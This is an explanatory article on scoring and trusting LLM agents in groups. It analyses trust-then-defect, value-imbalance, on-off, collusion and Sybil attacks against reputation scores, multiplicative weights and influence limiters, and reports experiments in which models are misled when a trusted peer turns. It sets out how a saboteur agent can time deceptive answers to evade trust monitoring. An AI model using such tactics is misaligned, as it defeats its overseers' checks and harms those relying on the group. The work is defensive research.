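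But the same result makes an early good record poor evidence of honesty. While honest agents and traitors behave identically, Bayes' rule leaves the estimated probability that an agent is honest unchanged. A Beta score nevertheless rises from 0.5 to 0.95 after 20 correct answers to easy questions, although a traitor would have given the same answers. The score can be a good estimate of how often the agent gets easy questions right, but it doesn't measure whether the agent will answer the important one truthfully.

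Impatient traitors are easier to catch. In the chain-store model, a weak store gives way to the first rival that enters if its discount factor is below $1/(a+1)$. The profit condition gives the same threshold if the game goes on indefinitely, because the store compares a saving of 1 now with a loss of $a$ in every later round. A trial period will therefore expose impatient agents but not patient ones.

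Operators may try to protect themselves by giving an agent trivial tasks first and more important ones later. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a related arrangement, though there the party with hidden motives is the one taking advice. An informed adviser reports to a decision-maker who may be secretly biased. A decision-maker who acts on the bias reveals it and gets no more useful advice, so she has a reason to act unbiased while larger decisions lie ahead. When the possible conflict of interest is large and the decision-maker's initial reputation is bad enough, stakes start small and grow in the equilibrium that is best for both sides. If there are many rounds, the stakes stay very small for a long time and then rise quickly towards the end.

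Increasing the stakes gradually can thus keep a profit-seeker honest for most of the relationship, but it also puts the largest stake near the end, when a biased party has the least reason to stay honest. The adviser in Atakan and colleagues' model accepts this risk because he benefits from communicating even with a biased decision-maker, and prefers not to expose her in the first round. An operator gets no such benefit from a saboteur. A saboteur that needs access to one important task will also do the trivial ones first.

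### Five trust models in a simulated market

Designers of early trust models usually tested them against sellers that cheated at random. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested five of these models against sellers that planned when to cheat. The simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used the attack being tested. An honest seller kept 25% of the price as profit, while a cheating seller shipped nothing and kept all of it. Buyers paid in advance and learned 14 days later whether the seller had cheated them.

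One of the models was the Beta score, calculated from all the buyers' pooled reports. TRAVOS uses the same kind of count, but buyers rely on their own experience once they have enough of it. Yu and Singh's model also combines a buyer's own experience with reports from others, but it separately measures how much the buyer doesn't know. Tran and Cohen's model uses only the buyer's own experience.

The fifth model, Basic Trunits, works more like a deposit. A seller needs trust units to make a sale, and more expensive sales require more units. The market operator holds those units until the buyer reports back, then returns them with some extra if the seller was honest. A seller who cheated loses them.

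Kerr and Cohen gave the trust models favourable conditions, in which buyers always reported honestly and could see every other buyer's reports. The table shows the average cheating seller's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, over the last 500 days of a 1,000-day run. A figure above 100 means cheating paid better than honesty.

| Trust model | Random cheating | Value imbalance | Feedback delay | Several attacks at once |
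|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 146 | 139 | 6,765 |
| Beta score | 63 | 126 | 59 | 288 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 225 | 74 | 613 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 200 | 270 | 723 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 35 | 101 | 578 |

In the value-imbalance attack, sellers were honest in small sales and cheated in large ones, keeping the ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum. Only Basic Trunits made the attack unprofitable, because the units at risk grew with the price. The Beta score failed because it counted cheap and expensive sales equally. TRAVOS did worse, apparently because buyers with enough experience of a seller stopped considering other buyers' warnings.

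Weighting marks by value would also have helped in the three-agent example. Suppose each easy question is worth $1 and the system counts $100 as one full mark. The attacker's 20 right answers then add only 0.2 to its success count, giving it a weight of 0.18. The honest agents have 0.11 each, so together they outvote it. The attacker would need a hundred times as many easy questions to get its original weight back. But honest agents can't gain much weight on small tasks either, so the vote is close to an equal one until some agent has a record on large tasks.

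Feedback delay, which Kerr and Cohen call reputation lag, lets an attacker cheat repeatedly before anyone knows about the first offence. Their attackers traded honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15, and then switched to new accounts. The attack hurt the Beta score and TRAVOS only in the first cycle. By the second, buyers seem to have found sellers they could trust, and they preferred those to newcomers. Basic Trunits should have resisted the attack because a seller can't use the same units for two sales at once, but every new account started with free units.

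Delay is also a problem for groups of agents that make forecasts. If the outcomes arrive a month later, an attacker can give false forecasts all month with its old weight. In the three-agent example, an attacker that gave ten false answers before the first mark arrived would have a weight of 3.04 for all ten, and its weight would drop to 0.65 only afterwards. A later version of the trunits system, described by Such, limits how fast a seller can make sales. An operator could similarly limit how many unmarked answers an agent may have outstanding before its weight falls.

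Kerr and Cohen also point out a weakness of Basic Trunits that they call surplus trust. A seller gains extra units with every honest sale, and if its business isn't growing, it can spend them on cheating without losing any honest trade. A vote has the same weakness, since the attacker with 100 easy answers builds up enough trust for six betrayals.

In the last test, each attacker opened several accounts and used a different attack in each. It did not need to know which trust model the market used, because the accounts whose attacks failed made no sales. Cheating paid at least 2.9 times as much as honesty under every model, even though Kerr and Cohen chose the attackers' settings arbitrarily and did not tune them. Much of the attackers' profit probably depended on free accounts, since opening one, cheating from the first day and then abandoning it also earned more than honesty under all five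 models.

The market was easy for these attackers in some respects. Two thirds of the sellers were dishonest, although Kerr and Cohen argue that successful cheating would attract more cheats anyway. Buyers also chose the seller with the highest score, so an attacker with the top score got the whole sale. The closest equivalent for LLM agents is a system that gives each task to the best-rated agent. If agents vote instead, the honest ones can still stop an attacker when their combined voting weight is large enough.

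### Alternating phases and partial betrayals

An attacker that wants to stay in the group can alternate between good and bad phases. In the three-agent example, suppose the honest agents are each right 80% of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1 for each and 16 to 1 when both agree. An attacker that gives 17 correct answers for every false one has odds of 17 to 1, so in the long run it can keep outvoting them on one question in 18. Adding a forgetting factor of 0.9 to the Beta score gives the same figure on average, because forgetting reduces the weight of old betrayals as well as old correct answers. *Attacks and Defences*, a chapter of an open textbook on trust, explains that in an on-off attack, an attacker that learns how quickly the system forgets can misbehave, wait for the misbehaviour to be forgotten, and start again.

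Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved a general version of this for four kinds of trust model, including Yu and Singh's and a family of probabilistic models. For each of them, an attacker can choose a cycle of good and bad behaviour that exploits the model indefinitely. No single finite cycle works against a fifth model, called AER. They also proved that the attacker needs more good acts in each successive cycle to reach a given level of trust.

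Mixing good work with bad also slows detection. In a simulation with LLM agents in *DART* (2026), one attacker's reputation fell from 0.50 to 0.06 within two rounds, while the scores of two others that sometimes worked honestly fell more gradually. Names for these attacks vary. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) calls a trust-then-defect attack "trust camouflage", and Zhang and colleagues call theirs "on-off" even though the attacker never switches back to good behaviour.

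A colluding group can also use what Zhang and colleagues call an adaptive attack. All its members build good records, but only some take part in a given betrayal. The others answer honestly and keep their scores for later. This weakens the attack in a vote, because their honest answers count against the false one. The tactic works better in a system that assigns each task to a single agent, since one member can then do the damage alone while the others remain among the best-rated candidates for the next task.

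When the whole group attacks together, it can defeat a much larger honest majority. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a geometry problem in which three highly rated attackers give the same wrong answer and seven honest agents give the right one. With log-odds weights and the records from the 20-question example, the attackers would win, because three agents with perfect records have a combined weight of 9.13, while seven agents who each answered 16 questions correctly have a combined weight of 8.57. A cap on clone groups would reverse the outcome if the attackers all ran on the same model and the honest agents ran on different ones. If the attackers used three different models, the cap would not reduce their weight.

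## What damage limit can a scoring rule guarantee?

Every formula described so far fails against some pattern of attack, and a designer can't test every pattern in advance. But a few scoring rules have a proven limit on the group's total losses. The limit holds whatever the agents do, even if the attackers know the rule and work together.

### The multiplicative-weights rule

The best-known of these rules is multiplicative weights, which researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory discovered independently. In the version that Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) set out in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, every agent starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the system picks one agent at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and uses that agent's answer. A judge then gives every agent's answer a loss between 0 and 1, and the system updates all the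 weights:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} \times (1 - \eta \times \text{loss})$$

The learning rate $\eta$ can be at most one half. At a rate of 0.1, an agent loses a tenth of its weight for a completely wrong answer. A right answer leaves its weight unchanged, so an agent gains influence only when others make mistakes.

Let $L$ be the group's expected total loss, $L^*$ the total loss of its best agent, and $N$ the number of agents. Then

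$$L \le (1+\eta)\,L^* + \frac{\ln N}{\eta}$$

The proof follows the sum of all the weights, which starts at $N$. Since each agent's chance of being picked is its share of this sum, every question multiplies the sum by 1 minus $\eta$ times the group's expected loss. That factor is at most $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$, so the final sum is at most $N e^{-\eta L}$. The best agent's final weight is at least $(1-\eta)^{L^*}$, and one agent's weight can't exceed the sum, so

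$$(1-\eta)^{L^*} \le N e^{-\eta L}$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by $\eta$ and using the fact that $-\ln(1-\eta) \le \eta + \eta^2$ for rates up to one half gives the bound.

The proof doesn't depend on why an agent was wrong, so the bound holds even if agents share a blind spot, coordinate their lies, or look at the current weights before deciding whether to lie. It covers clone groups and trust-then-defect attacks whether or not the system detects them. But the judge has to mark every agent's answer correctly, including answers the system didn't use, and the bound is only useful if at least one agent performs well over the whole run.

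If the system takes a weighted vote instead of picking an agent at random, the limit on its mistakes is twice as high. No deterministic rule can avoid this factor of two. Suppose two agents always disagree and an adversary controls which of them is right. The adversary can make the answer with more weight wrong every time, and so the group's answer too, even though one of the agents must be right at least half the time. Picking at random prevents this because the adversary can't predict the choice. But it also gives an agent with 5% of the weight a 5% chance of deciding an important question on its own.

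### What the limit allows in a betrayal

With five agents and a rate of 0.1, the term $\ln N/\eta$ is about 16. If a loss of 1 represents the largest possible loss on any question, and that loss is $10,000, the group could lose about $161,000 even if its best agent never made a mistake. A system that faces only ten such questions can lose at most $100,000, so the limit doesn't rule out any possible loss.

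A higher rate reduces this term but increases the other one. At a rate of 0.5, this term is only about 3, but the group may also lose one and a half times as much as its best agent. A designer who knows the number of questions, $T$, in advance can choose a rate of $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$, which limits the group's excess loss over its best agent to at most $2\sqrt{T \ln N}$. For five agents and 1,000 questions, this is about 80 top-stake losses. The excess per question shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, so the guarantee is useful when harm builds up from many small errors, but much less so against a saboteur that needs only one of those 80 losses.

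Scaling losses by the largest stake protects against value imbalance for the same reason that weighting marks by value protects a Beta score. If the largest stake is $10,000, a mistake on a $1 question is a loss of 0.0001 and hardly affects anyone's weight.

If the system counts every mistake as 1 regardless of the stake, the bound limits the number of mistakes but not the money lost. Suppose every tenth question is worth $10,000 and the others $1. In every ten questions, an honest agent gets one $1 question wrong, while an attacker gets only the $10,000 question wrong. Their mistake counts are equal, so their weights stay about equal, and choosing between them at random loses about $5,000 on average on each $10,000 question for as long as the system runs. Using only the honest agent would lose $1 per ten questions.

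With losses scaled by stake and a rate of 0.1, each lie reduces the attacker's weight by a tenth, while the honest agent's mistakes barely reduce its own. The lies cost the group about $68,000 in total, however long the attacker continues. The bound for two agents is $69,000, so this attack nearly reaches it. The bound assumes that the designer knows the largest possible loss beforehand. If a question worth $100,000 turns up, the dollar limit rises tenfold.

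### An attacker that times its lies

In *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) study how much an attacker can gain from timing alone when all questions matter equally. The group they model has one honest agent, which is right with probability $\mu$, and one attacker, which always knows the right answer and chooses whether to give it. The group's loss on a question is the share of the weight behind the wrong answer.

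An attacker that always lies soon loses its weight, and the group's long-run error rate is then $1-\mu$, the same as the honest agent's. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (2020) shows, for an earlier version of the model, that an attacker that must fix its whole plan in advance can do no better than this. Bayraktar and colleagues let the attacker see the history before each answer, and prove that it can then push the error rate above $1-\mu$ permanently, but not above $1-\mu^2$.

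In the proof, the attacker lies when its weight is at a chosen level. If the honest agent is right, the attacker's weight drops by one step. The attacker then tells the truth until the honest agent makes a mistake, which restores the attacker's weight, and then it lies again. The attacker is therefore wrong only when its influence is high.

Suppose the honest agent is right 80% of the time, both agents start with equal weights, and a wrong answer halves an agent's weight. The attacker's share of the total weight then alternates between one half and one third. In the long run, the attacker lies on 20% of questions, so it is as accurate as the honest agent and an accuracy score can't reveal the attack. Yet the group's error rate is 22.7%, compared with 20% for either agent alone.

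Bayraktar and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights can't resist a malicious expert, but the damage is small if the learning rate $\eta$ is small. The general bound limits the long-run error rate to $(1+\eta)(1-\mu)$, which is lower than their limit whenever $\eta$ is less than $\mu$. In the example, the error rate is at most 30% with a learning rate of 0.5 and 22% with a learning rate of 0.1.

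They also show that a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ on question $t$ brings the long-run error rate back to $1-\mu$. However, the weights then respond slowly to late betrayals. With their settings, a wrong answer cuts an agent's unscaled weight by about 21% on the 100th question, but by only 2% on the 10,000th. An attacker that waits that long can tell many lies before it loses its influence.

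### When the best agent changes

Multiplicative weights compares the group with the one agent that did best over the whole run. This is a poor comparison after an attacker defects, because a long good record may keep it the "best" agent for some time.

Suppose five agents answer questions of equal stake by weighted vote, with a learning rate of 0.1. One attacker answers 1,000 questions perfectly, while each of the four honest agents has an average loss of 0.2 per question. The attacker can then lie and win about 180 votes in a row, even if the honest agents make no further mistakes. It would be better to compare this group with one that followed the attacker until it started lying and an honest agent afterwards.

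Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, prove limits of this kind. As Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) explain in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, the fixed-share version of the rule adds one step. After each ordinary update, every agent gives up a small fraction $\alpha$ of its share of the total weight, and the system divides the collected weight equally:

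$$\text{new share} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{updated share} + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

No agent's share can fall below $\alpha/N$, so an honest agent can recover quickly when the attacker starts lying. In the example, with $\alpha$ at 1%, the honest agents together still have about 35% of the weight after the attacker's 1,000 good answers. They outvote it after six lies instead of about 180. But this minimum also lets the attacker regain its majority with about eleven honest answers, so an on-off attack still works.

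The guarantee weakens with each change of best agent. If the best of $N$ agents changes $k$ times in $T$ questions, the extra loss compared with the best sequence of agents is at most proportional to $k \log N + k \log(T/k)$. For five agents that forecast probabilities, with squared error as the loss and a weighted average as the group's forecast, Bousquet and Warmuth's formula gives a limit of about 22 for one change in 1,000 questions, compared with about 3 for no change. These limits are again multiples of the largest possible loss, so following a changing best agent shortens a betrayal but doesn't prevent the first harmful one.

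Bousquet and Warmuth also propose sharing the collected weight according to the agents' past weights. When a few agents take turns being best, this lets the system return quickly to one that did well before. It would also return influence to a traitor faster, since a traitor had a large weight in the past.

### The influence limiter

Another approach makes each agent earn its influence by improving the group's results. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) summarise such a method, which they published in 2007. They designed it for recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. Companies have a motive to fake these ratings, and a side market had emerged that sold high ratings on the news site Digg.

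The influence limiter processes ratings one at a time and records the prediction before and after each one. When the target user later gives her own opinion of the item, the system checks whether each rating moved the prediction closer to that opinion or further away. A rater gains credit equal to any reduction in error its rating caused and loses credit equal to any increase. On the next item, the system limits each rater's influence so that the harm it could do does not exceed its credit.

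The designer gives each account a small starting credit so that newcomers can have some influence. To limit the total damage from an attacker with $n$ accounts to $c$, the designer sets this credit to $c/n$. Each account can then do at most $c/n$ more harm than good, so all $n$ together can do at most $c$. This limit holds no matter how few of the other raters are honest.

The same method could work for LLM agents that estimate the probability that a code change is safe. Suppose the group's estimate is 50%, and an agent with a credit of 0.01 thinks it should be 90%. If errors lie between 0 and 1, one way to enforce the limit is to move the estimate only 1% of the way toward 90%, to 50.4%. If the change turns out to be safe, the move has reduced the error by 0.004, and the agent's credit rises to 0.014. If the change turns out to be unsafe, the credit falls to 0.006. After 14 successes like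 the first, the agent's credit exceeds 1, and it can move the estimate all the way. Resnick and Sami's method also gives a rater who wants influence a reason to rate honestly, provided the measure of error rewards honest probabilities, as squared error does.

The limiter is much harder to exploit with easy questions than an accuracy score. When the group's estimate is already right, an agent that agrees with it earns nothing, whereas a Beta score would count another success. However, the first agent to answer an easy question correctly can earn credit that a later agent can't, so an attacker should not be able to choose its place in the answering order.

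A trust-then-defect attacker can still use its credit to do harm with one false answer, but it must first have improved earlier results by nearly as much as it now harms this one. The group therefore ends up at most $c/n$ worse off than if it had ignored the attacker throughout. If the system measures errors without regard to stakes, value imbalance defeats this protection, as it does the multiplicative-weights bound. If it measures them in dollars, the attacker has to save the group almost $10,000 before it can cause a $10,000 loss. That should deter a profit-seeker for whom the help is expensive to provide, but a saboteur may be willing to provide it.

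Resnick and Sami count only the immediate change in the prediction after a rating, not the harm a false rating does by distorting how the system interprets later ones. They describe this harm as more serious in recommender systems than in prediction markets. It could also be serious in a debate between LLM agents. If an attacker persuades two honest agents to repeat its mistake, they lose credit for the changes they make to the estimate, while the attacker loses credit only for its own change. Collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others would prevent this, but the agents would lose any benefit from discussion.

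### Why a robust rule must ignore good information

The limiter wastes information because it can't distinguish an honest newcomer from an attacker. In the code example, the group might have benefited from moving its estimate to 90% on the first question, but the limiter let it move only to 50.4%. A starting credit of 0.0001 guards against 10,000 accounts instead of 100, but only doubles the number of successes the agent needs to gain full influence, from 14 to 28. Resnick and Sami's upper limit on the information lost per honest rater also grows logarithmically, in proportion to $\log(n/c)$.

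In a second paper, from 2008, they prove that this loss of information is unavoidable in the worst case. Any system that limits the immediate damage from $n$ fake accounts to $c$ must discard information from each genuine rater, and the amount also grows with $\log(n/c)$. Their proof uses attackers that guess at random, because it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed rater from a lucky guesser.

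The logarithm arises because each yes-or-no question eliminates about half of the fake accounts that are guessing. If an attacker opens 1,000 accounts, about 31 will get the first five questions right by chance, so a perfect record on five questions is weak evidence of skill. It takes about ten questions to get down to one account with a perfect record, or about 20 if the attacker opens a million accounts. If an attacker can open unlimited accounts, no finite record is long enough to be good evidence of skill, and a robust system has to ignore everybody. Resnick and Sami draw the same conclusion from their theorem. A scoring formula alone therefore can't solve the problem of free identities, and the operator has to make them scarce or costly.

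*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) gives a protocol for a related problem, where the members of a community must repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. The worst-case damage per user grows more slowly than the average number of interactions and doesn't depend on the number of users. The guarantee holds separately for every group of honest users, so groups with incompatible tastes can share one system.

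### Scores based on what participants report about one another

The influence limiter uses the target user's opinion as an outside check. Many reputation systems lack such a check and calculate scores from participants' reports about one another. Cheng and Friedman (2005) prove in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no such rule can resist Sybil attacks if it is symmetric, meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of reports, so swapping two participants' names just swaps their scores. The theorem concerns a fixed network of reports and must exclude trivial rules, such as one that gives everybody the same score.

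For example, suppose Ann has the highest score in a small network because many others report good dealings with her, and Bob has a low score. Bob creates a fake account for every member and has these accounts copy all the real members' reports about one another. The fake Ann then has the same position in the copy as the real Ann has in the original. A symmetric rule must give them equal scores, so Bob controls an account that scores as well as the network's most trusted member.

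An asymmetric rule can avoid this by treating some participants differently from the start. EigenTrust, for example, relies on members the designer trusts in advance, and an attacker can copy their reports but not their status. A rule can also calculate scores from one participant's point of view. In a maximum-flow rule, trust flows through a network in which each link's capacity is the amount of trust one participant has in another. Your score for a stranger is the greatest flow that can reach him from you. If Bob's fake accounts connect to honest members only through Bob, none of them can receive more trust than Bob does.

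Cheng and Friedman describe conditions under which path- and flow-based rules of this kind are Sybil-proof, but they define a successful attack narrowly. As Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) explain in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, an attack succeeds under this definition if a fake account scores higher than the attacker or overtakes someone who used to rank above him. The combined score of the fake accounts isn't considered. Maximum flow is Sybil-proof by this definition, but if Bob has a score of 5, he can have a hundred fake accounts that also score 5. Each could use that score to obtain services in a market, and together they would have a weight of 500 in a weighted vote.

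Stannat and colleagues therefore compare what all of an attacker's accounts can gain with what he has contributed. Their weaker goal is to keep the ratio of gain to contribution finite, so that an attacker who wants unlimited work from the others must also do unlimited work for them. Limiting scores doesn't guarantee this. For example, no score can exceed 1 in a personalised version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. An attacker can still get unlimited work by creating one fake account and reporting very large exchanges between it and his own account.

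For a vote, a system can calculate the flow to all the voters at once, so that they share the capacity of the same links. Bob's hundred accounts then have a combined weight of 5, the same as Bob alone. An operator that scores each LLM agent against an answer key may not need this calculation, because the theorem applies to scores based on participants' reports about one another.

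## Do language models rely on a peer's record, and are they misled when it turns?

An operator can keep track-record scores outside the agents and combine their answers with a formula. The operator can also put the record in an agent's prompt, the text a model reads before it answers, and let the model decide whom to believe. The second method is simpler to set up but has no proven limit on losses, so the operator has to rely on experiments. The main experiments are from 2026, and models released since then may use records differently.

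### Records that small models ignored

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a model five past questions and then a new one, each with the peers' answers. The record doesn't mark which past answers were right, so the model has to judge them itself. One past question is about the first day of spring in the United States. Jack answers April 1, Mary April 21, Tony May 21 and George March 21. A model that can answer this question correctly can credit only George, but it learns little about any peer from a question it can't answer.

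The first experiments had two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, for right answers. On mathematics and programming problems, the models got 84% to 87% right when they could see the peers' reasoning. Models trained to work alone got 38% to 65%.

The models could have achieved this without the record, by choosing the more convincing of the two current answers. Zhou and colleagues checked for this with their Flip test, in which the peer with the perfect record gives a wrong answer on the final question only, while the other peer gives the right one. A model that trusts the record should follow the wrong peer and lose accuracy. But the models mostly ignored the record. When they could see the peers' reasoning, the largest loss was 5.4 percentage points, and in two of the four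 cases accuracy rose slightly. When they saw only the peers' answers, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in three cases and rose by 8 in the fourth.

They didn't rely much on their own judgment either. When both peers gave wrong answers to the final question, accuracy fell to 20–49% with reasoning visible and 5–14% without it. Ignoring the record protected these models from a peer that turned only when the other peer was right.

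### Making a model use the record

Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two steps. In the first, the model sees only the record and summarizes how reliable each peer is. In the second, it gets this summary instead of the record, along with the new question and the peers' answers. Since the model assesses the peers before it sees their new answers, a confident argument in those answers can't influence the assessment.

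Zhou and colleagues tested two versions. In one, the model writes a free-form summary, which may list scores, such as five out of five for Tom and none out of five for John, Jack and Tony. In the other, the model must name the most trustworthy peer. Small models trained on the second version get a separate reward for naming the right one.

When the two peers gave only their answers, the named-peer version raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 73% to 81% on mathematics and from 76% to 89% on programming. When they also showed their reasoning, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 100% on both. The gains depended on separating the steps. When Zhou and colleagues added the reward for naming the right peer to the original one-step method, accuracy on programming with bare answers fell from 76% to 55%. The model had learned to guess the reliable peer's name from the current answers instead of using the record.

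The main tests used four peers and harder questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In the adversarial setting, one model wrote all the peers' arguments, with one peer defending the right answer and three defending wrong ones. The baseline model saw the same current answers but no record. On MMLU-Pro with reasoning visible, the two-step method raised the small Qwen 3-4B's score from 79% to 90%, while the much larger Qwen 3-30B scored 81% without a record. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 88% to 99%.

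Gains were smaller and less consistent when the peers were four different models that all tried to answer correctly. The strong peer was Gemini 3 Flash, and the two Gemini models gained little from identifying it. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because it had the same knowledge as those two models, as in the clone-group problem.

The adversarial records were unusually easy to interpret. One peer was right on every past question and the others were wrong on every one, so a model could identify the reliable peer by solving just one of those questions. A model that can solve half of them will solve at least one of five about 97% of the time. Honest agents' records usually differ by less. An agent that is right 80% of the time will get all five right about a third of the time, and its record will then look the same as that of an agent that never errs.

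A record may hurt models that can't solve the past questions. On GPQA, with bare answers, an untrained Qwen 3-8B scored 42.5% without the record and 35% to 37.5% with the two-step method. After training, it still named the right peer only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. DeepSeek V3.2 and the other larger models that Zhou and colleagues checked did so at least 85% of the time.

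Even a very short record can influence a strong model. With only two past questions, the free summary raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 83% to 89%. With eight, accuracy rose from 82% to 97%. An attacker may therefore need only a few good answers to gain a model's trust, although Zhou and colleagues ran the Flip test only with records of five questions.

### When the reliable peer turns

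Zhou and colleagues repeated the Flip test with five models using the two-step method in the adversarial setting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The figure before each arrow is for a reliable peer that stays right, and the figure after it is for one that turns wrong on the final question. A flip can't affect a model that isn't given the record, so the "no record" columns have one figure each.

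| Questions | Model | Answers only: no record | Answers only: free summary | Answers only: named peer | With reasoning: no record | With reasoning: free summary | With reasoning: named peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3-4B | 70.0 | 85.6 → 62.2 | 82.2 → 63.3 | 78.9 | 90.0 → 62.2 | 90.0 → 65.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3-8B | 71.1 | 77.8 → 66.7 | 83.3 → 62.2 | 71.1 | 76.7 → 62.2 | 82.2 → 56.7 |
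| MMLU-Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3 | 92.2 → 52.2 | 87.8 → 77.8 | 80.0 | 93.3 → 63.3 | 91.1 → 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5-mini | 84.4 | 85.6 → 81.1 | 87.8 → 78.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 → 80.0 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 96.7 → 46.7 | 97.8 → 66.7 | 87.8 | 98.9 → 52.2 | 98.9 → 65.6 |
| GPQA | Qwen 3-4B | 47.5 | 60.0 → 60.0 | 62.5 → 47.5 | 62.5 | 60.0 → 57.5 | 70.0 → 52.5 |
| GPQA | Qwen 3-8B | 45.0 | 50.0 → 45.0 | 50.0 → 42.5 | 50.0 | 57.5 → 52.5 | 52.5 → 47.5 |
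| GPQA | DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5 | 80.0 → 72.5 | 82.5 → 62.5 | 80.0 | 82.5 → 65.0 | 85.0 → 62.5 |
| GPQA | GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 87.5 → 80.0 | 85.0 → 75.0 | 75.0 | 82.5 → 80.0 | 85.0 → 82.5 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 87.5 | 95.0 → 50.0 | 97.5 → 35.0 | 87.5 | 92.5 → 55.0 | 95.0 → 65.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash lost 42 points on average, with losses ranging from 30 to 62.5. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21 on average, and GPT-5-mini never lost more than 10. The test sets had only 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, so one question is worth 1.1 or 2.5 points. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but Gemini's losses are far too large to be chance.

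They also can't be due to ignorance. Working alone, Gemini 3 Flash got 90% of the GPQA questions right, yet it scored as low as 35% when a trusted peer gave a wrong answer. GPT-5-mini was weaker alone, at 82.5%, but never fell below 75% on those questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini weighs the record against its own checking and sometimes rejects the trusted peer's answer. It also gained the least from an honest record on MMLU-Pro.

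Zhou and colleagues interpret the falls in accuracy as confirmation that the method works as intended, since a model that ignored the record would not have become less accurate. The falls also measure how much harm a peer that defects can do. In their impact statement, Zhou and colleagues warn against over-reliance on "historically reliable peers who may later fail or become compromised".

Whether a record is worth using depends on how often trusted peers turn. With reasoning visible and a free summary, Gemini 3 Flash scored 11.1 points higher on MMLU-Pro with an honest peer's record than with no record, and 35.6 points lower when the peer turned. If all questions matter equally, the record is worth using unless the trusted peer betrays the model on more than 24% of them. With one betrayal in 20 questions, the model is still well ahead. But if that question is worth more than about six times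 as much as each of the others, the model loses more on it than it gains from the record on the other 19.

A careful model might rely less on a record when more is at stake. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar in investment games, where one model decides how much money to entrust to another. At higher stakes, attempts to build trust beforehand made DeepSeek invest less than it did without them. But those attempts relied on rapport, which is weaker evidence than a record of right answers.

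The Flip test differs from a realistic betrayal in two ways. The right answer comes from a peer that was wrong on all five past questions, so to answer correctly, the model must side with that peer against one with a perfect record. In a group with several honest agents, some peers with good records would also give the right answer, and the losses would probably be smaller. The test also ends after one betrayal, so it doesn't measure how quickly a model would stop trusting the peer that misled it.

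A simple partial remedy is for the model to solve the question itself first, then consider its solution alongside the peers' answers. This gives it a way to check the current answer instead of relying on the record. Zhou and colleagues tried this on GPQA with all four peers giving wrong answers. It improved accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, and raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 35% to 55% with bare answers and a named peer. But that is well below the 90% Gemini achieved with no peers, and they did not try the remedy in the Flip test.

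### Paying to check a teammate

A model can also show trust by not checking a teammate's work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this in a survival game where each check costs a coin. Four agents, A to D, must find a four-part password. Each agent has one arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part. For the other parts, an agent can see which teammates have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.

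In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another puzzle, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees all the surviving agents, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. An escaped agent's score is the number of coins it has left.

The model under test plays A, B and C, while D follows a script that sets which games it answers wrongly. Nobody tells the other agents when D is wrong, so they must infer it, for example when a volunteer dies or a check gives an answer that conflicts with D's. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a copy that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game and the percentage aimed at D.

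| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong in game 1 | % aimed at D, no memory | % aimed at D, D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24.3 | 24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 23.6 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7.1 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14.4 | 19.8 |
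| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 25.6 | 21.7 |

When D was always right, the four stronger models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks than their memoryless versions. GPT-5.4-mini made about 40% fewer, and the paper is inconsistent about whether this drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's number of checks hardly changed.

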